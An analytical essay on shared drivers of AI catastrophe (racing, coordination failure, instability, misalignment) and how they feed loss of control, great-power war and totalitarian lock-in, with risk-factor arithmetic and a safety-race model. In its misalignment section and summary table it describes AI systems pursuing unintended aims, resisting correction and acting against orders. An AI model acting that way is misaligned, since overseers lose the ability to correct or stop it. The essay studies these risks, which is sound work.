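# Shared causes of AI catastrophe: how competition, coordination failure, instability and misalignment lead to loss of control, war and totalitarian rule

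## The catastrophes and the causes they have in common

Researchers who study the worst risks from advanced artificial intelligence tend to name a few catastrophes. People might lose control of AI systems, the strongest states might go to war with one another, or a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove might come to power. Different specialists study each catastrophe, mostly separately, but the catastrophes share many causes. For example, a race between two governments to build the most capable AI can lead engineers to skip safety tests, frighten the government that is behind into attacking, and leave the winner with more power than any court or parliament can check. A *shared driver* is a condition, such as this race, that raises the probability of more than one catastrophe. A *pathway* is the chain of events that leads from a driver to one particular catastrophe.

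### Three outcomes

*Loss of control* is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says that humans, rather than orangutans or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to learn from one another and work together. Machines more intelligent than people could take that position from them. This could happen without a robot army if companies and ministries handed their research, network security and most of their purchasing to AI systems, and the systems then started to work towards something their makers never wanted. Officials who noticed might find that they could not switch the systems off without shutting down the economy as well. Loss of control can happen suddenly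 or over years, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats these two forms as separate risks.

*Great-power war* is war between states that have global interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals. *AI Governance*, a University of Oxford research agenda by Allan Dafoe (2018), lists several ways AI could cause such a war. A state might start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Two states might go to war inadvertently because a crisis had become too complex to understand, or because automated systems escalated it faster than people could follow. Nuclear weapons make any such war a possible catastrophe for everyone. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *AI Governance*, gives the number of warheads on high alert as 2,000.

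*Totalitarian lock-in* occurs when a regime that controls nearly all of public and private life becomes practically impossible to remove. Dafoe's agenda lists technologies that might make such a regime robust: advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover everyone. Autonomous weapons matter because a ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd has always needed officers to pass on the order, and officers sometimes refuse, whereas these weapons need no soldiers.

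The three catastrophes differ in how permanent they are. Lock-in is permanent by definition, and loss of control may well be. Humanity might recover from a great war, though possibly not from the events it led to.

### Four drivers

*Competition* is the pressure on actors, whether firms or states, who stand to lose when a rival gets ahead. An *AI race* is a contest in which actors speed up AI development mainly to get ahead of rivals. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) extends the familiar worry that racing developers cut corners on safety to other things people value, such as privacy and relative equality. When the contest is intense and protecting any of these would reduce performance, decision-makers have a reason to sacrifice it.

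*Coordination failure* occurs when all parties would be better off with joint restraint but do not achieve it. Competition does not always lead to it. Rival airlines compete hard but accept the same safety inspections, because a regulator obliges all of them to. Great powers have no higher authority to make and enforce laws, so their last resort is force. Scholars of international relations call this situation *anarchy*. States in this position usually restrain each other through arms control, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to highly general AI.

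Anarchy can produce a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Suppose one country builds AI systems that track submarines, to protect its coast. Its rival relies on submarine-based nuclear missiles to retaliate after an attack. The rival cannot tell whether the tracking is meant for defence or a first strike, so it builds more missiles or prepares to launch them sooner. The first country has spent a great deal of money and is in more danger than before, although neither government wanted to attack.

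*Instability* means that the balance of power shifts quickly, or that a small clash can grow before leaders can stop it. Dafoe's essay describes turbulence between countries, firms and social groups, in which old bargains break down, trust declines and some actors gamble on seizing an advantage. In the extreme case, a government, company or AI system gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate every rival. Critics doubt that any AI system will get that far ahead of the rest. But even the expectation could do harm, because a state that believes its rival is about to gain such a lead has a reason to race harder or strike first.

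*Misalignment* is the driver that lies in the AI systems themselves. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In the narrow sense of *alignment*, which Dafoe's handbook chapter uses, an AI agent is aligned when its goals are the intentions of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In 2018 Dafoe had used a wider sense, alignment with human values. A surveillance system that does exactly what a secret police force wants is aligned in the narrow sense but hardly in the wide one. The narrow sense is more useful for thinking about tyranny because it distinguishes an AI system that disobeys its principal from one that obeys a bad principal.

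### How a catastrophe can also be a cause

The same event can be both an outcome and a driver of other catastrophes, and war is the clearest example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that even if a great-power war did not itself destroy humanity's prospects, it could push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones. A government at war would also be reluctant to let engineers spend another six months testing an AI system.

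Totalitarian rule would also be a catastrophe in its own right, and Dafoe's essay adds that it could amplify other dangers by making government less competent. The essay doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that officials who fear punishment are slow to report problems.

Misalignment is a possible cause of catastrophe, although many writers use "misaligned AI" as the name of the catastrophe itself. Engineers can catch and retrain a misaligned system before it harms anyone. Loss of control requires misalignment, a system capable enough to resist correction, and people who have given it the opportunity. Misalignment also has earlier causes. Safety measures plausibly take time and resources, as Dafoe's agenda notes, so a race makes a badly aligned system more likely.

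The table below sets drivers against outcomes. Each cell gives one pathway, and most cells could hold several.

| Driver | Loss of control | Great-power war | Totalitarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Developers cut safety work to stay ahead and release systems they cannot correct. | Militaries field fast but unreliable AI weapons, and a clash escalates. | The winner of a race gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to rule unopposed. |
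| **Coordination failure** | Developers who would all prefer to slow down carry on, because none trusts the others to stop. | Rivals cannot agree on limits to weapons that endanger both. | Opponents of a regime fail to act together while they could still remove it. |
| **Instability** | Leaders in a crisis hand decisions to systems that nobody has tested properly. | A state that expects to fall behind attacks while it still can. | Economic and political shocks discredit the old order and bring radicals to power. |
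| **Misalignment** | AI systems pursue unintended aims and resist correction. | A military system acts against its orders, and the other side takes this for an attack. | Fear of uncontrollable AI persuades people to accept an all-seeing central authority. |

Some of these cells have stronger support than others. Political scientists were studying how shifts in power lead to war decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, so the cell that links instability to war rests on a large literature. The column on totalitarian rule rests more on reasoning about what new technology would permit. Its last cell, which links misalignment to totalitarian rule, is the most indirect. Dafoe warns in a handbook chapter that any political cure for anarchy between states risks excessive centralisation and, put strongly, global totalitarianism. Fear of misaligned AI would be one motive for attempting such a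 cure, but nobody has observed this.

### Where the approach came from

Dafoe's 2018 agenda named four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, and the erosion of values by competition. He described all four as *negative externalities*, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them, and said these would cross borders and generations. He concluded from this that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. Anyone who expects alignment to be a very hard technical problem will find "sufficient" too strong.

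By 2022 the four sources had become four *risk clusters*, in the chapter that opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock, Chen and colleagues edited:

- **Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism.** Totalitarianism now has a social history. AI may weaken the position of workers, on which the relative equality beneath democracy depends, and may polarise public debate. Such shocks could destabilise the social order, while surveillance and autonomous weapons make a dictatorship harder to overthrow.
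- **Great-power war.** AI may speed up escalation, shift power between states, reward whoever strikes first and add new means of destruction.
- **Control, alignment and political order.** Dafoe compares the control of AI with the old problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, which societies have solved only in patches. Coups and corporate scandals are the failures. He expects the two problems to intertwine as AI makes some of these bodies more powerful.
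- **Value erosion from competition.** Here no single disaster need occur. If military and economic competition goes on ungoverned for long enough, the organisations and machines that survive are the ones that compete best, whether or not anybody would have chosen the world they make.

Value erosion doesn't fit neatly with the other clusters because its driver and outcome are hard to separate. Dafoe treats a race in which competitors cut corners on safety as one example of value erosion, the wider pattern of giving up values to gain an advantage.

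The concept of *structural risk* appeared between the two works. Analysts had been sorting AI dangers into *misuse*, where somebody uses a system unethically, and *accidents*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on one person who might have behaved better. Structural risk is the danger that arises when a technology changes the surroundings and incentives in which people act. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On a prominent account of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that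 historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. They suggest that in many such situations, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

The surroundings also influence the technology. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. Most real cases are probably mixed in this way, so the three categories are more useful for asking what contributed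 to an event than for classifying it.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defined a *risk factor* as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not the factor could be such a catastrophe itself. A *security factor* lowers that probability. Ord also proposed a way to measure how much a factor matters. Dafoe's essay took up the idea the same year and compared it to medicine, where someone who wants to prevent cancer deaths may do more good by reducing smoking than by investing in chemotherapy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then applied the idea to AI that already existed, arguing that surveillance systems and an emerging arms race could raise existential risk without any machine of human-level intelligence.

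### Lists that put causes side by side

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the subject differently, into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes these as sources of risk rather than outcomes, but it still puts an AI race on the same level as rogue AIs, giving each its own section and remedies.

A single disaster can fall under several of these headings. For example, a company might rush a system to market because a rival is close behind, and its managers might dismiss a warning from their own staff. If the system then pursues a flawed objective and cannot be stopped, the event involves a race, an organizational failure and a rogue AI. An analyst who added up a separate probability for each heading would count the event three times, and one who filed it only under rogue AI would look for a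 technical remedy and leave the race unaddressed. Hendrycks and colleagues devote a section to connections between risks, and they remark that severe malicious use could destabilise society and make other risks more likely. Their list also covers cases that a scheme of four drivers tends to miss, such as a laboratory with a poor safety culture and no rival.

Chin reviewed many overviews of AI risk, found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective", and then proposed six risks, with geopolitical risk listed separately from the two forms of loss of control. Organizing the risks into a table of drivers and outcomes is also partly subjective. Whether the table is a good guide to action depends on how much of the total danger each driver accounts for.

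## How to measure a cause that feeds several risks

The simplest way to find out how much danger a driver accounts for is to imagine the world without it. In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, Ord imagines a button that would guarantee a century without great-power war. Pressing it would lower the total risk of existential catastrophe by some amount, and that amount is the contribution of great-power war. If X stands for an existential catastrophe, F for the factor, and Pr(X | F) for the probability of X given a certain level of F, then:

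> contribution of F = Pr(X | F at its present level) − Pr(X | F at its lowest level)

A war can be absent, but other factors come in degrees. Governments always distrust each other somewhat, though the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other more in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1990. An analyst can subtract the risk at one level of a factor from the risk at any other level, and can compare the present level with a worse one to see how much the risk would rise.

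The full difference can be a poor guide to what a small effort would achieve. Suppose two governments would let each other inspect their data centres only if they trusted each other a great deal. Raising trust from very low to low would then hardly reduce the risk, although raising it all the way would reduce it a lot. A charity that can only move a factor slightly needs to know how steeply the risk changes near the factor's present level.

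Ord likes the measure because it allows a direct comparison between risk factors and the risks themselves. An analyst can estimate how much existential risk would fall over the century without asteroid strikes, do the same for great-power war, and compare the two reductions. Ord says people who care about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who works on easing tension between the United States and China. Yet the risk from asteroids is far below 1% over a century, and he attributes more than a percentage point of existential risk to great-power war.

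The comparison assumes that existential catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity, an assumption that the EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* states openly. This is reasonable if each catastrophe destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a permanent dictatorship, or the reverse, would have to weight the outcomes before adding them up.

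### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Epidemiologists use a similar measure called the *attributable fraction*, the share of disease cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. They take a population's actual risk, subtract the risk it would face without the exposure, and divide the result by the actual risk. The fractions for several exposures can add up to more than 100%.

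The textbook case is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which children cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, so an ordinary diet damages their brains. A strict diet from birth prevents nearly all of the damage, and without the mutation there would be none. Almost 100% of the damage is therefore attributable to the mutation, and almost 100% is also attributable to an ordinary diet.

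Most diseases are more complicated. Imagine 100 deaths from lung cancer among shipyard workers who smoked and handled asbestos. Ten would have died without either exposure, 20 died because of smoking alone, 10 because of asbestos alone, and 60 only because they had both exposures. Without smoking, 80 would have survived, and without asbestos, 70 would have. These fractions add up to 150% because both include the 60 workers who would have been saved by removing either exposure. Removing both would have saved 90 people.

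Existential risk factors overlap in the same way. Ord's figure for each factor assumes that the other factors stay as they are. Once one factor has been eliminated, eliminating the next will usually lower the risk by less than its own figure. This overlap is encouraging because it means there are several places to stop a catastrophe, but it also makes it hard to divide the total risk among the factors and budget for each one separately.

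### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measure treats a shared driver. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense AI race. With a race, the probabilities are 8% for loss of control, 4% for great-power war and 3% for totalitarian lock-in. Without a race, they are 3%, 2% and 1%. Suppose also that the race is the only thing connecting the three, so once we know whether it happens, one catastrophe doesn't change the probability of the others.

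With a race, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance of at least one. Without a race, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, which leaves 5.9%. The two cases are equally likely, so the total risk is their average, 10.1%. The table shows how this total changes if someone removes only one item.

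| Change | Total risk afterwards | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| End the race | 5.9% | 4.2 |
| Abolish loss of control | 4.9% | 5.2 |
| Abolish the war pathway | 7.4% | 2.7 |
| Abolish totalitarian lock-in | 8.3% | 1.8 |

The reductions add up to 13.9 points, although the total risk is only 10.1%. Ending the race and then eliminating loss of control would reduce the total risk by 4.2 points in the first step but only 2.9 in the second, because the race caused much of the danger of losing control.

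The race matters more because it feeds several risks. Someone who studied only loss of control would estimate that ending the race reduces risk by 2.5 points, and would miss another 1.7 points that come from war and lock-in. But eliminating loss of control would still reduce risk by more than ending the race, even though loss of control feeds no other risk in the example. A cause that feeds several risks can therefore matter less than one large risk that also has other causes.

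The ranking depends on the guessed probability of the race. If it were 90% instead of 50%, ending the race would save 7.6 points and abolishing loss of control would save 7.0. The two savings are equal at about 75%. Two people could therefore agree on all the effects of a race and still disagree about whether to work on the race or on loss of control.

Nobody can eliminate any of these problems, so it also matters how much a realistic effort could reduce each one. Suppose a sum of money could lower the probability of a race by a tenth, from 50% to 45%. That would reduce the total risk by 0.42 points. If the same sum could lower the probability of war by a fifth, whether or not there is a race, the total would fall by 0.55 points. The second project would be better, even though it addresses a smaller problem that leads to only one outcome.

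Ord has a related worry, and calls the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation". Better education and many other things that people already support are probably security factors, so someone who wanted to work on one of them anyway could easily persuade themselves that it is a good way to prevent human extinction. A factor can also be so large that almost everything influences it and each project makes only a tiny difference. Ord normally compares causes by their importance, their tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and their neglectedness (how few people are already working on them), but the size of a risk factor measures only importance.

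A driver that slightly worsens one large risk can also be far more dangerous than one that multiplies several small risks. Ord had trouble constructing a case in which extreme climate change contributed much by making other disasters worse. Suppose there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that extinction risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, so the warming would add about 1 in 22,000. His estimate for AI is 10%, from a 50% chance that someone builds machines more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Raising that risk by a tenth would add one percentage point.

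### Estimates for great-power war

Ord guesses that removing great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total at 1 in 6, which would make war's contribution 1 in 60, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. He reached the tenth by judgement, reasoning that states with no prospect of fighting each other would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his advice to readers of *The Precipice* that the book's figures for individual risks are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", and a fraction of such a figure is at least as uncertain.

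In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) tried to estimate the danger by splitting it into separate chains of events, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along each chain. He had read several book-length literature reviews and spoken to about 20 experts, though he stresses that he isn't one himself. His best guess was a 35% chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100, and a 10% chance of one that killed more people than the Second World War.

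Clare's model puts the existential risk from great-power war by 2100 at between 1% and 2%. More than 99% of this comes from weapons that don't exist yet. Clare thought it more likely than not that someone would invent a transformative military technology this century. He estimated a 30% to 70% chance that a state would use it if there was a war, and a 0.5% to 25% chance that this use would cause an existential catastrophe. Without a war, his estimates were 5% to 30% and 0.1% to 15%.

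These ranges also show why the subtraction in Ord's measure matters. If we take 50% for the invention and the midpoint of each of the other ranges, the risk of a technological catastrophe is about 3.2% with a war and 0.7% without one. Guaranteeing peace would remove the difference of 2.5 points, but not the remaining 0.7%. Since the chance of war is 35%, war contributes about 0.9 points. This calculation is rough, because Clare's model uses the whole ranges and not their midpoints. The ranges are so wide that, with the invention still at 50%, the risk if there is a war is below 0.1% using the lowest figures for the other two steps and almost 9% using the highest.

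The other chains add very little. Clare supposed that a large nuclear exchange would have perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests. He estimated a risk of about 1 in 10,000, if a war happens, for a second disaster that strikes while humanity is still recovering.

He also put the chance of lock-in at 1 in 10,000, by multiplying a 1% chance that a global totalitarian takeover follows the war by a 1% chance that it is permanent enough to count. He counts a takeover as permanent only if there is no variation in values anywhere in the world and no hope of any in future, so even a dictatorship that held half the planet for ever would not qualify. The estimate also covers only regimes that come to power after a war, so it is little help in estimating the risk of totalitarian lock-in as a whole.

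Clare remarks in a footnote that his total "lines up nicely" with Ord's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clare knew Ord's estimate and the two are not measuring quite the same thing. The cooperation and disarmament Ord expects would come as much from an end to the fear of war as from an end to fighting, and he mentions the Cold War as a possible example of a great-power war. Clare describes how tension could raise existential risk without any fighting, by blocking treaties and speeding up weapons research, but he left these effects out of his model because he was too unsure of their size. If they are as large as Ord's reasoning suggests, Clare and Ord must disagree about something else for their totals to match.

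### Estimates for competition, misalignment and power

Ord's and Clare's figures don't separate the effects of an AI race or of misalignment. A Delphi study provides some evidence on these effects. In this kind of survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

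The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody introduces further measures aimed at AI, and once for a world in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the three risks closest to this subject.

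| Risk | Experts claiming relevant knowledge | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |

These numbers are much higher than Ord's or Clare's, mostly because the threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Humanity would recover from a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

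Adding the three figures would also be a mistake. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, so a disaster caused by a rushed, misaligned system could count under two headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

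The figures also don't measure a contribution in Ord's sense. The experts estimated how likely a catastrophe from competition was, but not how likely the same harm would be without competition. The gap between the two scenarios is closer to such a measure, since it shows how much the experts thought sensible policy could reduce each risk. Their estimates fell by almost 60% for competitive dynamics, about half for misalignment and about 40% for power centralization. One reading is that it is easier to restrain a race than to undo a concentration of power. An expert on the panel called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the firms that build AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

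Saeri and colleagues advise caution about such readings because they described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind, and because risks that start higher have more room to fall. The starting levels cannot explain this contrast, since power centralization started higher than competition and fell less. But the difference in how far the two fell is still suggestive at best, because different groups of experts rated the two risks and their estimates were uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for business as usual ran from 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

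All of the estimates may also be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The experts also rated the risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

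### Causes that recur

Another approach is to leave the total aside and look for causes that keep turning up. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, did this for a group of conflicts that Clare's model leaves out, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They traced the ways in which such conflicts could lead to great-power war, to catastrophic terrorism and to loss of control over AI. Five variables recurred across these pathways:

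- **The quality of the information environment**, or how well leaders and citizens can tell true reports from false ones. Fabricated videos and disinformation make it harder for governments to communicate in a crisis.
- **The compression of decision timelines.** Leaders in Cold War crises often had hours to decide, and AI-enabled weapons may leave them less.
- **Great powers' perception of threat**, meaning how dangerous they believe one another to be.
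- **The diffusion of capabilities** to smaller states and armed groups. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Conflict zones can spread practical knowledge of such weapons, although what has spread from them so far is human skill and not knowledge of AI.
- **The erosion of norms**, the shared expectations that restrain how states and armed groups use new technology.

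Kempkey and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, further research and efforts to reduce the risks should prioritize these variables, because changing one would affect several pathways at once. In the worked example, other things were not equal, and the shared driver came second.

The study doesn't estimate the size of any effect, so it cannot show whether the effects are equal here. Kempkey and colleagues break the risk of great-power war into factors that multiply together: the rate of smaller conflicts, the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. They then judge in words whether AI and smaller conflicts would raise or lower such quantities, using British intelligence analysts' scale for terms such as "likely". These terms express only how confident they are about the direction of an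 effect. For instance, they think it highly likely that skills and weapons from conflict zones will raise the success rate of catastrophic terrorism as AI advances, but the rise could be very small. For loss of control, they considered the evidence too thin even for this kind of breakdown.

Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge two problems with treating each pathway separately. If the pathways reinforce one another, the combined danger is greater than their analysis implies. But if several pathways share a cause, their analysis may count it more than once, and they think this is a particular problem for the diffusion of AI capabilities. They point out the shared causes but don't try to work out which error is larger. All of the pathways also depend on smaller states and armed groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

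Another weakness of counting how often a variable recurs is that the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the pathways. Splitting one pathway into two adds an appearance for every variable on it, even though the world hasn't changed. A recurring variable is a good place to look for a large effect, but the analyst still has to show that the effect exists.

### Why the numbers can mislead

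The most obvious objection to all of these estimates is that their inputs are guesses. Clare expects some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten as research improves. He argues that his main conclusion would still hold, because the pathways differ from one another by even more. He is probably right if only one probability changes. But the estimate for lock-in is a product of two guesses, and if both rose from 1% to 10%, the risk of lock-in after a war would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. That is about a third of the 3.2% obtained above for future weapons in a war, and too large to ignore. Writing the guesses down at least lets critics see which ones matter. Anyone who chooses to work on one risk rather than another is making similar guesses, usually without stating them.

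A chain of multiplied probabilities also leaves out feedback. For example, new weapons can make rivals more afraid of each other, which can lead them to build more weapons. Clare reports that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" his model, partly because it runs in only one direction. The model also omits rogue states and regional crises that draw in great powers, as the Balkan crisis did in 1914.

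In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject using one formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of AI catastrophe. They argue that the importance of each factor depends on the pathway. Blocking an essential step makes that pathway less dangerous, but the effect on overall risk remains unclear until someone has also examined the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share. They give no probability of extinction, which avoids false precision but leaves a government that can afford only one of two programmes with no way to choose between them.

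The worked example has the same gap, since it treats the race as the only link between the three catastrophes. If a war made governments more willing to hand decisions to untested AI systems, or helped a dictator take power, then preventing wars would reduce the overall risk by more than 2.7 points.

Causes can also be confounded, which means something else produces both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. Distrust between two governments could start an AI race and also make them more likely to fight. Wars would then be more common alongside races, even if racing did nothing to cause them. Suppose this explains the whole difference between the 4% and 2% chances of war in the example. Ending the race without reducing the distrust would leave the chance of war at 4% wherever there would have been a race, and the total risk would fall by 3.3 points instead of 4.2. Ord's imaginary button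 avoids this problem in principle, because it changes one factor and leaves its causes alone, but real evidence seldom isolates a factor in this way. Epidemiologists can compare thousands of smokers with similar non-smokers, but researchers studying AI catastrophe have no large set of similar centuries to compare with this one.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. A long economic stagnation would probably make politics more bitter, but it could also delay dangerous technologies. International tension makes treaties harder to reach, but Clare points out that it also gives states a reason to develop defences, and that a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. He suggests that Covid-19 could have been even worse if every country had followed a policy like that of the United States. In his hardest case, the 1930s, higher military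 spending by Britain and the United States might have made the Second World War more likely, but it would also have made Hitler more likely to lose. In Clare's model, the risk of lock-in is so small that such considerations hardly matter, but they could reverse the advice if that risk were estimated to be larger.

The same can happen in the worked example. Ending the race lowers the total risk from 10.1% to 5.9% only if the chance of totalitarian lock-in falls to 1%, as the example assumes. Suppose the only way to end the race were to put all advanced AI under a single authority. If this raised the chance of lock-in above about 5.4%, the total risk would exceed the original 10.1%.

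## How competition weakens safety

The worked example assumed that an AI race more than doubles the chance of losing control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of how a race could do this even when every developer wants the technology to be safe.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because nobody uses their systems.

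Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The model's predictions are its *Nash equilibria*, the situations in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which makes up for its lower capability, and win. Winning at that safety level is worth about *s* − *D*. The second team therefore undercuts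 the leader whenever

> *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *D*/*e*

The leader can choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is larger than 1) and still win the race. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it gains from every extra precaution as long as it wins.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 by accepting defeat and 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. At a safety level of 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by undercutting. When enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

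At enmity 0.4, the leader's payoff is 0.5 and the other team's is 0.3. If the leader could take every precaution without losing its lead, both payoffs would double, to 1 and 0.6. But if the leader did take every precaution, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *µ* set to 2, so the difference in capability between teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

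| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own, which leaves the leader less room for caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that similarly finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.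 With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows exactly how much caution would reduce its chance of winning, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

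### What later models change

The most artificial assumption in this model is that the highest score always wins. In research a weaker team is sometimes lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states through a quantity they call *decisiveness*, written *m*. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

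> probability that state 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety becomes *D*/*e* again, where *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, luck can easily cancel a small advantage and developers have little reason to give up safety for one. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, since everyone knows which efforts pay off. This seems to describe today's AI industry better than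 the early search for an atomic bomb. AI developers have known for years that more computing power and data give better systems, whereas estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

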